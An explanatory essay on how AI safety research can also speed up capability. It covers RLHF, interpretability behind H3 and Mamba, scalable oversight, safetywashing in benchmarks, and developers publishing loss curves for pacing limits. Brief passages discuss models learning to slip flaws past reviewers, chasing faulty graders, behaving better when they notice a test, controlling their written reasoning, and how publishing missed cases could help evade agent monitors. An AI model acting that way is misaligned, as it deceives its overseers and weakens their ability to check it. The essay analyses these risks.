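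In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI presented this training method as progress on alignment. It asked people to compare answers from the resulting models, called InstructGPT, with answers from GPT-3, its large model from 2020. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of the GPT-3 model with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, people preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time.

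A model that does what a request asks will often beat one that contains more information but ignores the request, so the small model could do better than the large one without containing more information. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of the task with each request, people preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 71% of the time, down from 85%. A skilled user could therefore have gotten part of the improvement from GPT-3 without new training. But for a company that sells to ordinary users, a model that is easier to use is a better product.

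Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He saw RLHF as a basic solution that researchers needed before they could attempt harder ones. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, in which models argue and a person judges, also depend on training a model with expensive human judgements. By building the simple version, researchers could also find out which predicted failures actually happened.

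Christiano also thought the harm was small, because safety researchers were a small part of the field, imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. He thought avoiding RLHF might even backfire, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress would then come more abruptly when they discovered what models could do. He guessed that his own work in those years had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

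Critics replied that Christiano had underestimated the effect of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. One commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF and estimated that the product had attracted about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano answered that the free, simple chat window mattered more, and that a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a similar effect.

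The evidence could not settle this. Christiano cited two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated answers and the other with RLHF, and said comparisons of the two showed a real but modest difference. Other commenters noted that the models might also have had different pretraining data. The critic pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's chatbot of early 2023, which behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable". But the claim that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF was an outsider's guess.

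When Christiano and the critic compared numbers, they disagreed less than it had seemed. An extra $10 billion was 2–5% of the critic's estimate of world investment in AI that year. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they would not have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently has real effects, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it means the early start was worthwhile only if safety researchers used the extra time well. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on models of GPT-3's size, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF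 and worked on something else.

By 2026 this is largely a dispute about history, since RLHF is long established and programs do much of the grading. But the more general worry about useful models remains. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to cause harm. The paper does not conclude that developers should abandon these techniques. Whether they should depends on how much the techniques reduce the danger of a misaligned model and how much they increase the danger of misuse.

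### How interpretability research influenced a new architecture

Mechanistic interpretability studies which calculations inside a model produce its behaviour. Safety researchers hope to use it to detect when a model is hiding its intentions. The same knowledge could help engineers build better models, and in one case engineers have described how it did.

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described parts of a model that they called induction heads. When a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and "Harry" appears again, an induction head finds what followed "Harry" the first time and predicts "Potter". The researchers argued that this simple ability accounts for much of how models learn from the text in front of them.

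Induction heads rely on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer, the standard design for language models, compares each token with all the earlier ones. The cost grows with the square of the text's length. State space models are a cheaper alternative. They read a text in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, which they update with each token:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

Here u_i is the new token, x_{i−1} is the old summary, x_i is the new summary, and A and B are tables of numbers that determine what the model keeps and what it adds. In 2022 these models were much worse than transformers at predicting text.

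In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used the interpretability research to find out why. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it has to remember pairs, so after "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" the right answer is 2. The existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the models could not remember a token that came after a particular event or compare tokens from different parts of the text.

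The researchers then designed a layer called H3 to supply both. One part keeps the most recent tokens, and another stores information for the rest of the text. The layer compares signals by multiplying them. In the example, it detects that "2" came right after "a" and stores the 2. When "a" appears again, the layer uses a second multiplication to output the 2.

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
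|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The models in the last column had about 125 million parameters and trained on the same amount of text. H3 closed most of the gap to the transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the transformer.

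Most of the hybrid's advantage in that last result came from mixing attention layers with state space layers. Fu and colleagues also added two attention layers to Gated State Spaces, which had failed the artificial tasks, and the resulting hybrid scored 19.8. The interpretability research contributed much more to the version without attention.

Other designers of model architectures also used the idea. *Hyena Hierarchy* (2023), which builds on H3, reports a design without attention that matched the quality of a GPT model with 20% less computation. *Mamba* (2023) describes a model trained on the induction task with texts of 256 tokens and tested on texts of up to about a million tokens.

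In 2023, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan considered whether people should publish interpretability research at all. They wrote that it could aid capability by directly producing an improvement, by inspiring one, as with H3, or by giving engineers tools to see more quickly whether a change to a model has worked. They knew of very few gains so far, but did not find this very reassuring, because interpretability had not yet done much for safety either and they expected its usefulness for both purposes to grow together.

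Hobbhahn and Chan also listed the benefits of publication. Alignment probably needs many people who can build on each other's results, and public work attracts newcomers and criticism. They recommended deciding case by case, because a basic discovery about how networks function could change how everyone builds them, while another example of a known mechanism is almost harmless. A few discoveries matter far more than the rest, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

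The post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* started another debate about H3. One commenter argued that interpretability was harmful on balance because capability is easier to improve than alignment and has more people working on it, so capability researchers will make more use of any discovery. He wanted researchers to focus on models' values, where a discovery would mainly serve alignment. Another commenter objected that if there are already many ways to improve capability, one more may add little, whereas a single workable approach to alignment could be extremely valuable.

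Chan replied that he knew of no interpretability-inspired advance that had lasted as models grew. That argument is no longer reliable. The chip company NVIDIA built its *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) models mostly from layers of Mamba-2, a successor to Mamba, along with layers that use only some of their parameters at a time and a few attention layers. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses this design at 550 billion parameters, and NVIDIA kept the hybrid design for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

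It is still unclear how much credit interpretability deserves. After reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability improves capability, but he noted that testing models on toy tasks was not new. Engineers might have found the same weakness without knowing about induction heads.

More recent research connects interpretability to training more directly. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes studies that used a model's attention patterns to decide how to distribute rewards in reinforcement learning. Some researchers regard improving models as a goal of interpretability, though Hobbhahn and Chan would have counted such improvements as a possible downside. The essay *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field partly by citing improvements that came from studying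 attention, and calls for methods with a clear path from analysis to better models.

### Supervising work that people cannot easily check

RLHF works only if people can recognise a good answer. They often can't when a model writes thousands of lines of code or a long scientific argument. Scalable oversight is research into how to reliably supervise work that people can't easily check, for example by having a second model point out mistakes.

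More accurate grading makes training both safer and more effective. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 work and 40 contain a hidden flaw. A hurried reviewer approves all 60 working programs and 30 of the flawed ones. A third of the rewarded programs are therefore flawed, and the model learns that it can succeed by writing flaws that reviewers miss. With an assistant that marks suspicious lines, the reviewer still approves all the working programs but only 5 of the flawed ones, and the flawed share of rewarded programs falls to about 8%. The model then has less reason to deceive its reviewers and gets more accurate feedback on its programming.

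Scalable oversight can remove an obstacle to further training. Developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to improve a model at work they can't grade, so a new grading method may let them train it on a whole new category of tasks. A company that had delayed a release because it couldn't supervise the model could also release it sooner. Both effects are commercially valuable, which gives companies a reason to keep such research private.

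Some researchers doubt that work on oversight methods is safety research at all. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined two sets of questions used in oversight experiments: GPQA, which contains very difficult science questions, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. Models' scores on both correlated strongly with their general capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods were ordinary ways to get better answers, labeled as oversight.

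Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because they measured how well models answer the questions unaided. An oversight experiment can use the same questions to measure whether a person who doesn't know the answer can get it from a model that may be wrong or dishonest. A capable model might answer well unaided and still mislead that person, so if researchers report only that answers became more accurate, readers can't tell whether oversight has improved.

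*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how alignment research done by AI agents could go wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The results could look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. Better oversight could catch such errors, but a grader that can judge an alignment study with no clear right answer could probably also help train agents to do other AI research.

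### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. To find out where this could happen, they compared models' scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests) with the models' general capability.

The researchers first collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100%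 means the rankings are identical, 0% means they are unrelated, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

For all benchmarks, a higher score meant a safer result.

| What the benchmark tests | Name | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
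| Answering difficult science questions | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Giving helpful answers in conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks | HarmBench | −31.4% |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so around half of the safety benchmarks, including the first five in the table, tracked capability about as closely as an ordinary capability test. A company could have improved its results on these benchmarks just by training a larger model. On the benchmarks with negative figures, more capable models did worse, so greater capability alone would not have solved those problems.

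The formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds together two quantities:

E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the model's stated confidence, p is how often it is right at that confidence, and E means the average. The first part measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a more knowledgeable model can get a better Brier score without becoming better calibrated.

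Ren and colleagues noted, however, that the Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on one model. A correlation across different models doesn't show what a particular method does. TruthfulQA scores rose with capability, but a researcher could still find a way to make one model more truthful without making it better at anything else. Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model constant, but thought they would not do this once a benchmark became popular. They also warned that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing of interest could have a correlation of zero.

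The models in that study are now obsolete, but newer work supports both the concern and the need for caution. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that the most capable models often had lower safety scores, and that a model's knowledge of dangerous biology might be independent of its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, models read records of agents' actions and decide which are unsafe. The benchmark's main score had a correlation of 76% with a test of general knowledge. But the share of safe records that models correctly labelled safe had a correlation of only 16% with the same test, down from 85% when the researchers had tested just nine models. Wang and colleagues also calculated that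 a program that labelled every record unsafe would get a better main score than five of the 21 models with valid results.

These results are a problem for basing decisions on a single correlation. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would support only projects whose measured correlation with capability is below a threshold. That correlation might change with the choice of formula or models. Ren and colleagues' method measures the correlation for benchmarks, so the fund might also reject a good technique for making models truthful because the usual test of truthfulness correlates with capability.

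### Comparing the gains at equal compute

A developer can learn more by testing whether the method raises capability at equal compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), and how large that gain is compared with the safety gain. The developer trains two copies of one model, one with the safety method and the other in the ordinary way, using the same total compute for each. It then compares them on capability and safety tests that it did not use in training.

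The developer can express the capability gain as the extra compute that a copy of the model without the safety method would need to catch up. Hyena, for example, needed 20% less compute than a GPT model to reach the same quality, which means the GPT model needed 25% more than Hyena.

For the safety gain, the developer can use the share of the remaining problem that the method solves:

(new score − old score) / (best possible score − old score)

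If a model tells the truth under pressure in 60% of cases and a method raises this to 80%, the method has halved the failure rate, from 40% to 20%.

Suppose one method solves half of a deception problem and gives a capability gain equivalent to 2% more compute, while another solves a tenth of the problem and gives a gain equivalent to 30% more. The first is mainly a safety method, while the second is mainly a way to build better models, even if its inventors call it a safety method. Developers have to weigh the safety gain against the capability gain, and no formula determines how much of one is worth how much of the other.

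*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model designed so that people can trace its output to understandable concepts and to its training data. It was competitive with open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differed from Steerling-8B in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of interpretability. If the interpretable design did cause the advantage, rivals would have a strong reason to copy it.

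In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models, with about 30 minutes on one chip for each attempt. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

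The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark that the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults the researchers had made proposals for. The comparison favored the agents because they could try about 150 methods and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results.

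Chen and colleagues checked each method's effect on general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the trained model was clearly worse than the original on any of the three. This check shows whether a method reduces capability, but a method that substantially increased capability would pass. To measure both effects, the researchers would have to report gains as well as losses, and compare each model with a copy that had received 30 minutes of ordinary training.

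The methods may well improve safety while adding almost nothing to capability, but a developer could also use the system that found them to raise scores on capability benchmarks. In that system, five agents worked in parallel, shared their results and built on whichever method scored best. Chen and colleagues published their code and warned that capability might improve faster than alignment because feedback on capability is easier to obtain.

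The test can also miss effects outside the laboratory. A comparison at equal compute would have shown that RLHF greatly improved how well a model followed instructions, and probably that it made a smaller difference to what a skilled user could get from the model, but it would not have predicted that a chatbot trained this way would attract 100 million users within about two months and draw billions of dollars into AI.

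## Progress figures published so that developers can agree on limits

Between September and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures about their own progress that they would not normally show a competitor. Developers need such measurements to agree on limits on the pace of AI development, so the figures are relevant to safety even though they contain no new safety method and don't describe a particular danger.

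### Why a limit needs a shared measure

Suppose three developers agree to stop at a certain level of capability until they can supervise their models better. Each wants to know that the other two have stopped at the same level, so all three need to measure capability the same way.

Without such a measure, outsiders can't easily check whether a developer has slowed down. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would be able to see when training began.

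Outsiders can check benchmarks more easily, but benchmarks become less precise as models start to solve their hardest tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes METR's best-known test, which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human programmer. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. If developers had agreed to stop at 20 hours, nobody could have said whether that model had exceeded the limit.

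A better measure would keep working as models improve and give comparable results at every company, but it would also show accurately which companies are ahead. If a developer rounds its figures to hide the size of its lead from rivals, overseers can't tell how close it is to the limit.

### Anthropic's measures of its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside AI companies. Anthropic published three internal measures in September 2026, shortly after Amodei's first call for pacing. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises them.

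One such figure is the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads. Anthropic estimates that it rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, when Claude took some part in more than 90% of the work. The rise is a clear warning about automation, but Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and another company might define "leading" differently.

Another measure covers the oversight of agents. Anthropic looked at more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at the same time. Its monitors checked over a billion decisions and blocked one in 47,000 while the agents were working. A separate monitor that reads records afterwards flagged one or two in every thousand. These rates could be low because the agents behave well or because the monitors miss things. Anthropic could find out by planting bad actions and counting how many the monitors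 catch, but publishing a description of the ones they missed would help anyone trying to evade the monitors.

The last measure is the share of research compute spent on safety, which was 6% in the week of July 13–20. Infobae also reports that safety projects received 12% of the compute that AI agents directed, and that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model. One week may not be typical, and the share depends on what counts as safety work, which is hard to decide for methods that also improve capability. Anthropic did not publish the total, so rivals can't work out its computing budget from the percentages.

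Rivals learned that a company can run tens of thousands of research agents at once and let AI lead a quarter of the work, without learning how to do it. Overseers learned how the work is done, but not how capable the resulting models are. Developers could in principle agree to cap the share of research that AI leads, though each would be deciding which of its own work counts as AI-led.

### What OpenAI published

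On November 22, OpenAI proposed measuring the models themselves by their log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. In the essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published results for 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5 and for a newer internal one. The Hindustan Times noted that developers typically treat such data as closely guarded trade secrets.

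Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The tester looks up the probability p that it gave to the token that really did come next, and averages over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Perplexity is e^L, where L is the log-perplexity. A model that has narrowed the next token down to ten equally likely candidates has a perplexity of 10, as HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* explains, and a log-perplexity of about 2.30. A model that always predicts correctly with certainty has a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

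If L is a model's log-perplexity, e^(−L) is the typical probability it gave to the correct token. This is a geometric mean, so confident mistakes lower it more than they would lower an ordinary average. If a model gives 90% to one correct token and 10% to the next, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 30%.

Pachocki does not state which logarithm base OpenAI uses. He equates the measure with cross-entropy loss, which standard machine-learning software calculates with natural logarithms, so the table also uses natural logarithms. With base 2, the probabilities would range from about 50% to 62%.

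| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Models expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The effect of these small steps multiplies over a long text. For a typical 100-token passage, a model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

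### The limit Pachocki proposed

Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates most of a model's abilities and that later training mainly draws them out. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing. OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once the value fell below 0.8. It had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to arrive one after another when it upgraded to a model at about 0.76. He stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. He expects more abilities at 0.68–0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

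Pachocki mainly worries that AI will do the same for pretraining research. Simple ideas in that field have gone unnoticed for years, so models could quickly find many of them, conceivably as soon as 2027. He also expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

He therefore proposed shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a successor to reading the chain of thought. They would then set the next limit.

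Pachocki listed four weaknesses of the measure. Companies use different training data and test sets, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. It also doesn't capture advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, which makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. Finally, nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, because code contains arbitrary choices, such as variable names, that no model can predict perfectly. If the lowest possible value were 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.30, the same fall would remove only about a sixth.

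Pachocki acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but wrote that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. He did not estimate how much publishing would help competitors.

### What a rival can do with a curve

OpenAI published the figures without the training data, architecture, model sizes or training compute, so a rival can't use the figures to build anything. A rival can't even place its own model on the curve without OpenAI's test code.

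Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, reported 0.819 for the company's MAI-2 Base, close to the figure for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft could make this comparison because it had permission to use the test code and its model has the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. According to Zvi, Suleyman also suggested that other companies might have to report bits per byte. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, with a total error of 300 bits, but one divides the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their errors per token are 1.2 and 1.5 bits, which makes the second model look worse, even though both have an error of 0.3 bits per byte.

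A rival can learn more from the shape of the curve. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A company dividing its budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning could take this as a reason to spend more on pretraining. In February 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* described growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". A developer that still believed this in November 2026 would have gained the most from OpenAI's figures.

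Most serious rivals probably no longer believed it. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) pointed out that the break in the curve matches what OpenAI had already made public. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had described the company's model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and people in the field generally knew that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining before that.

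Rivals can also use the curve to estimate dates. OpenAI's internal model from November had a log-perplexity of 0.732. If that keeps falling by 0.156 a year, OpenAI will reach 0.70 around February 2027 and 0.68 around March. An overseer who wants a limit in place before new capabilities appear needs this forecast, and a competitor would want it for planning its next release.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the Americans closely. Following closely lets them train on the leaders' outputs, copy efficiency gains that the leaders have already proven, buy the same practice environments more cheaply, and read about promising techniques. These advantages probably help a trailing company more than OpenAI's curve, which offers only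 evidence that better pretraining was possible.

### Praise, and doubts about the sudden fall

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Cotra said she hoped other companies would do the same, because perplexity was a natural measure to base limits on. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

The policy advocate Nathan Calvin went further and argued that Anthropic should publish its own numbers, because OpenAI wouldn't have published its numbers if they were very commercially sensitive. This doesn't quite follow, since OpenAI had said that publishing had a downside and accepted it. Zvi thought that securities law might prevent Anthropic from answering soon. The company had just sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until December 14, and investors could ask why a newly released figure had been missing from its prospectus.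 Anthropic published its curve on December 4 anyway.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the sudden fall was a measurement artefact. Zvi doubted this, but noted that OpenAI's test sample is small and that the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change.

If the fall is real, its cause matters. Pachocki attributed it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. gw likewise thought the most likely explanation was a backlog of ordinary research arriving all at once, and criticised METR for not including that explanation. A backlog would eventually run out, but progress could keep getting faster if AI is making the improvements.

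It is also unclear how closely lower perplexity tracks greater ability. METR found no matching break in its own capability index or Epoch AI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from three METR researchers, who suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs. A model that uses extra reasoning better can score higher on benchmarks with almost the same perplexity. If OpenAI's earlier models improved mainly in this way and its recent ones mainly through pretraining, the indexes could have risen steadily while perplexity stayed flat and then fell steeply.

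### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss alone

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki's essay and shared Anthropic's own pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) for models going back to the first Claude.

According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. Three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225. These values are far below OpenAI's, but the companies used different test data, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's models are better. METR thought Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's.

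Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss OpenAI had reported for several older models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
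| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses such gains. Kaplan also objects that once a limit existed, companies could make the loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing the final stage of pretraining or testing the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, and reinforcement learning could still produce an equally good product. A company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

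A limit on pretraining alone could also push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous because faulty graders can teach models to chase scores. As evidence, he published misalignment scores from automated tests of four models that went through the later stages of training together. Lower scores are better, and the smallest model, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 while the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67. But Fable 5.2 was the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so its better behaviour may not extend beyond the test. Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan called the result preliminary.

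The two companies disagree about which danger is greater. Pachocki fears that stronger pretraining will let models do more reasoning that nobody can read. Kaplan accepts that this happens, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models could, but replies that developers can strengthen the monitoring models along with the models they monitor. That may work for visible misconduct, such as breaking out of a test environment, but it's less clear that a stronger monitor could detect an intention that a model never writes down.

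Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, and the companies to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.

### What the capability index leaves out

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) introduced the index Kaplan prefers, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, much as examiners can compare students who took different exams if enough questions overlap. New benchmarks can then replace old ones that have become too easy.

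Anthropic's version is harder to check than Epoch AI's. According to web notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders can't repeat the calculation, just as they can't run OpenAI's test on its private code. Both companies have a good reason to keep their tests private, since a rival that obtained them could train on them, but an agreement between competitors would need someone independent to run the tests.

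The size of a gap on the index is also hard to interpret. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. This 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. But *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the intervals between scores on such scales depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Rivals can be fairly sure that Anthropic has a stronger internal model, but they cannot tell how much more it can do.

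### The disclosure about compute

Anthropic also disclosed the same day that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ calculations in a single run, although compute remained perhaps the most important resource for research as a whole.

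Lawmakers can use this information directly, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for their strictest duties at 10²⁶ FLOPs. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, McCandlish says that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, even though the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

A lower threshold would also go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could use 10²⁵ calculations to do what took 10²⁶ about fifteen months earlier.

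The compute figure is probably more useful to some rivals than either company's loss curve. A developer with few advanced chips might have assumed that it could not train a frontier model. It now knows that a single training run can cost much less than outsiders had estimated, and that better algorithms are worth looking for. McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

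Anthropic did not say which models fell below the line or by how much. On LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the scale of AI training, noted that "most" models could exclude the Mythos and Fable series. He used the new figure, along with assumptions about Anthropic's profit margins and how efficiently its chips run, to lower his estimate of the size of the Opus 4 models from about 650 billion active parameters to 450 billion. He also inferred from the loss curves that both companies were probably continuing to pretrain existing models instead of always starting from scratch. These are guesses, but a rival with better data of its own could make more accurate estimates.

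The same discussion, in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), raised a problem for international agreements. One proposal, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms, on the theory that exploiting them would require large computing clusters, which inspectors would monitor. If a dangerous model needs less compute than the plan's designers assumed, a hidden cluster might be enough, and the published algorithms would help whoever had one. Nesov replied that the most dangerous abilities might still need more than 10²⁶ calculations.

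### Whether published milestones could start a race

Pachocki told every developer that the range 0.68–0.70 would probably bring transformative new capabilities. Companies that want those capabilities could treat the range as a target. Some early reactions were competitive. Suleyman endorsed OpenAI's transparency and, in the same message, announced how close Microsoft's model was to OpenAI's. 机器之心 ran a headline describing Anthropic's contribution to a debate about slowing down as the exposure of three generations of extremely strong internal models.

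A developer's visible lead can also encourage others to speed up. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic induces others to race when it races to build the most capable models to set an example of responsibility. That effect predates the published curves and doesn't depend on them. The leading developers were already trying to lower their loss, and they could see from one another's products that it was worthwhile. The figures are more likely to influence investors and executives, who previously had no simple way to compare developers' pretraining progress.

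A scoreboard might even help with one of Kaplan's objections. A company wants its loss to look high when it is subject to a limit, but low when it is trying to impress investors. If both audiences see the same number, the company has less to gain from distorting it.

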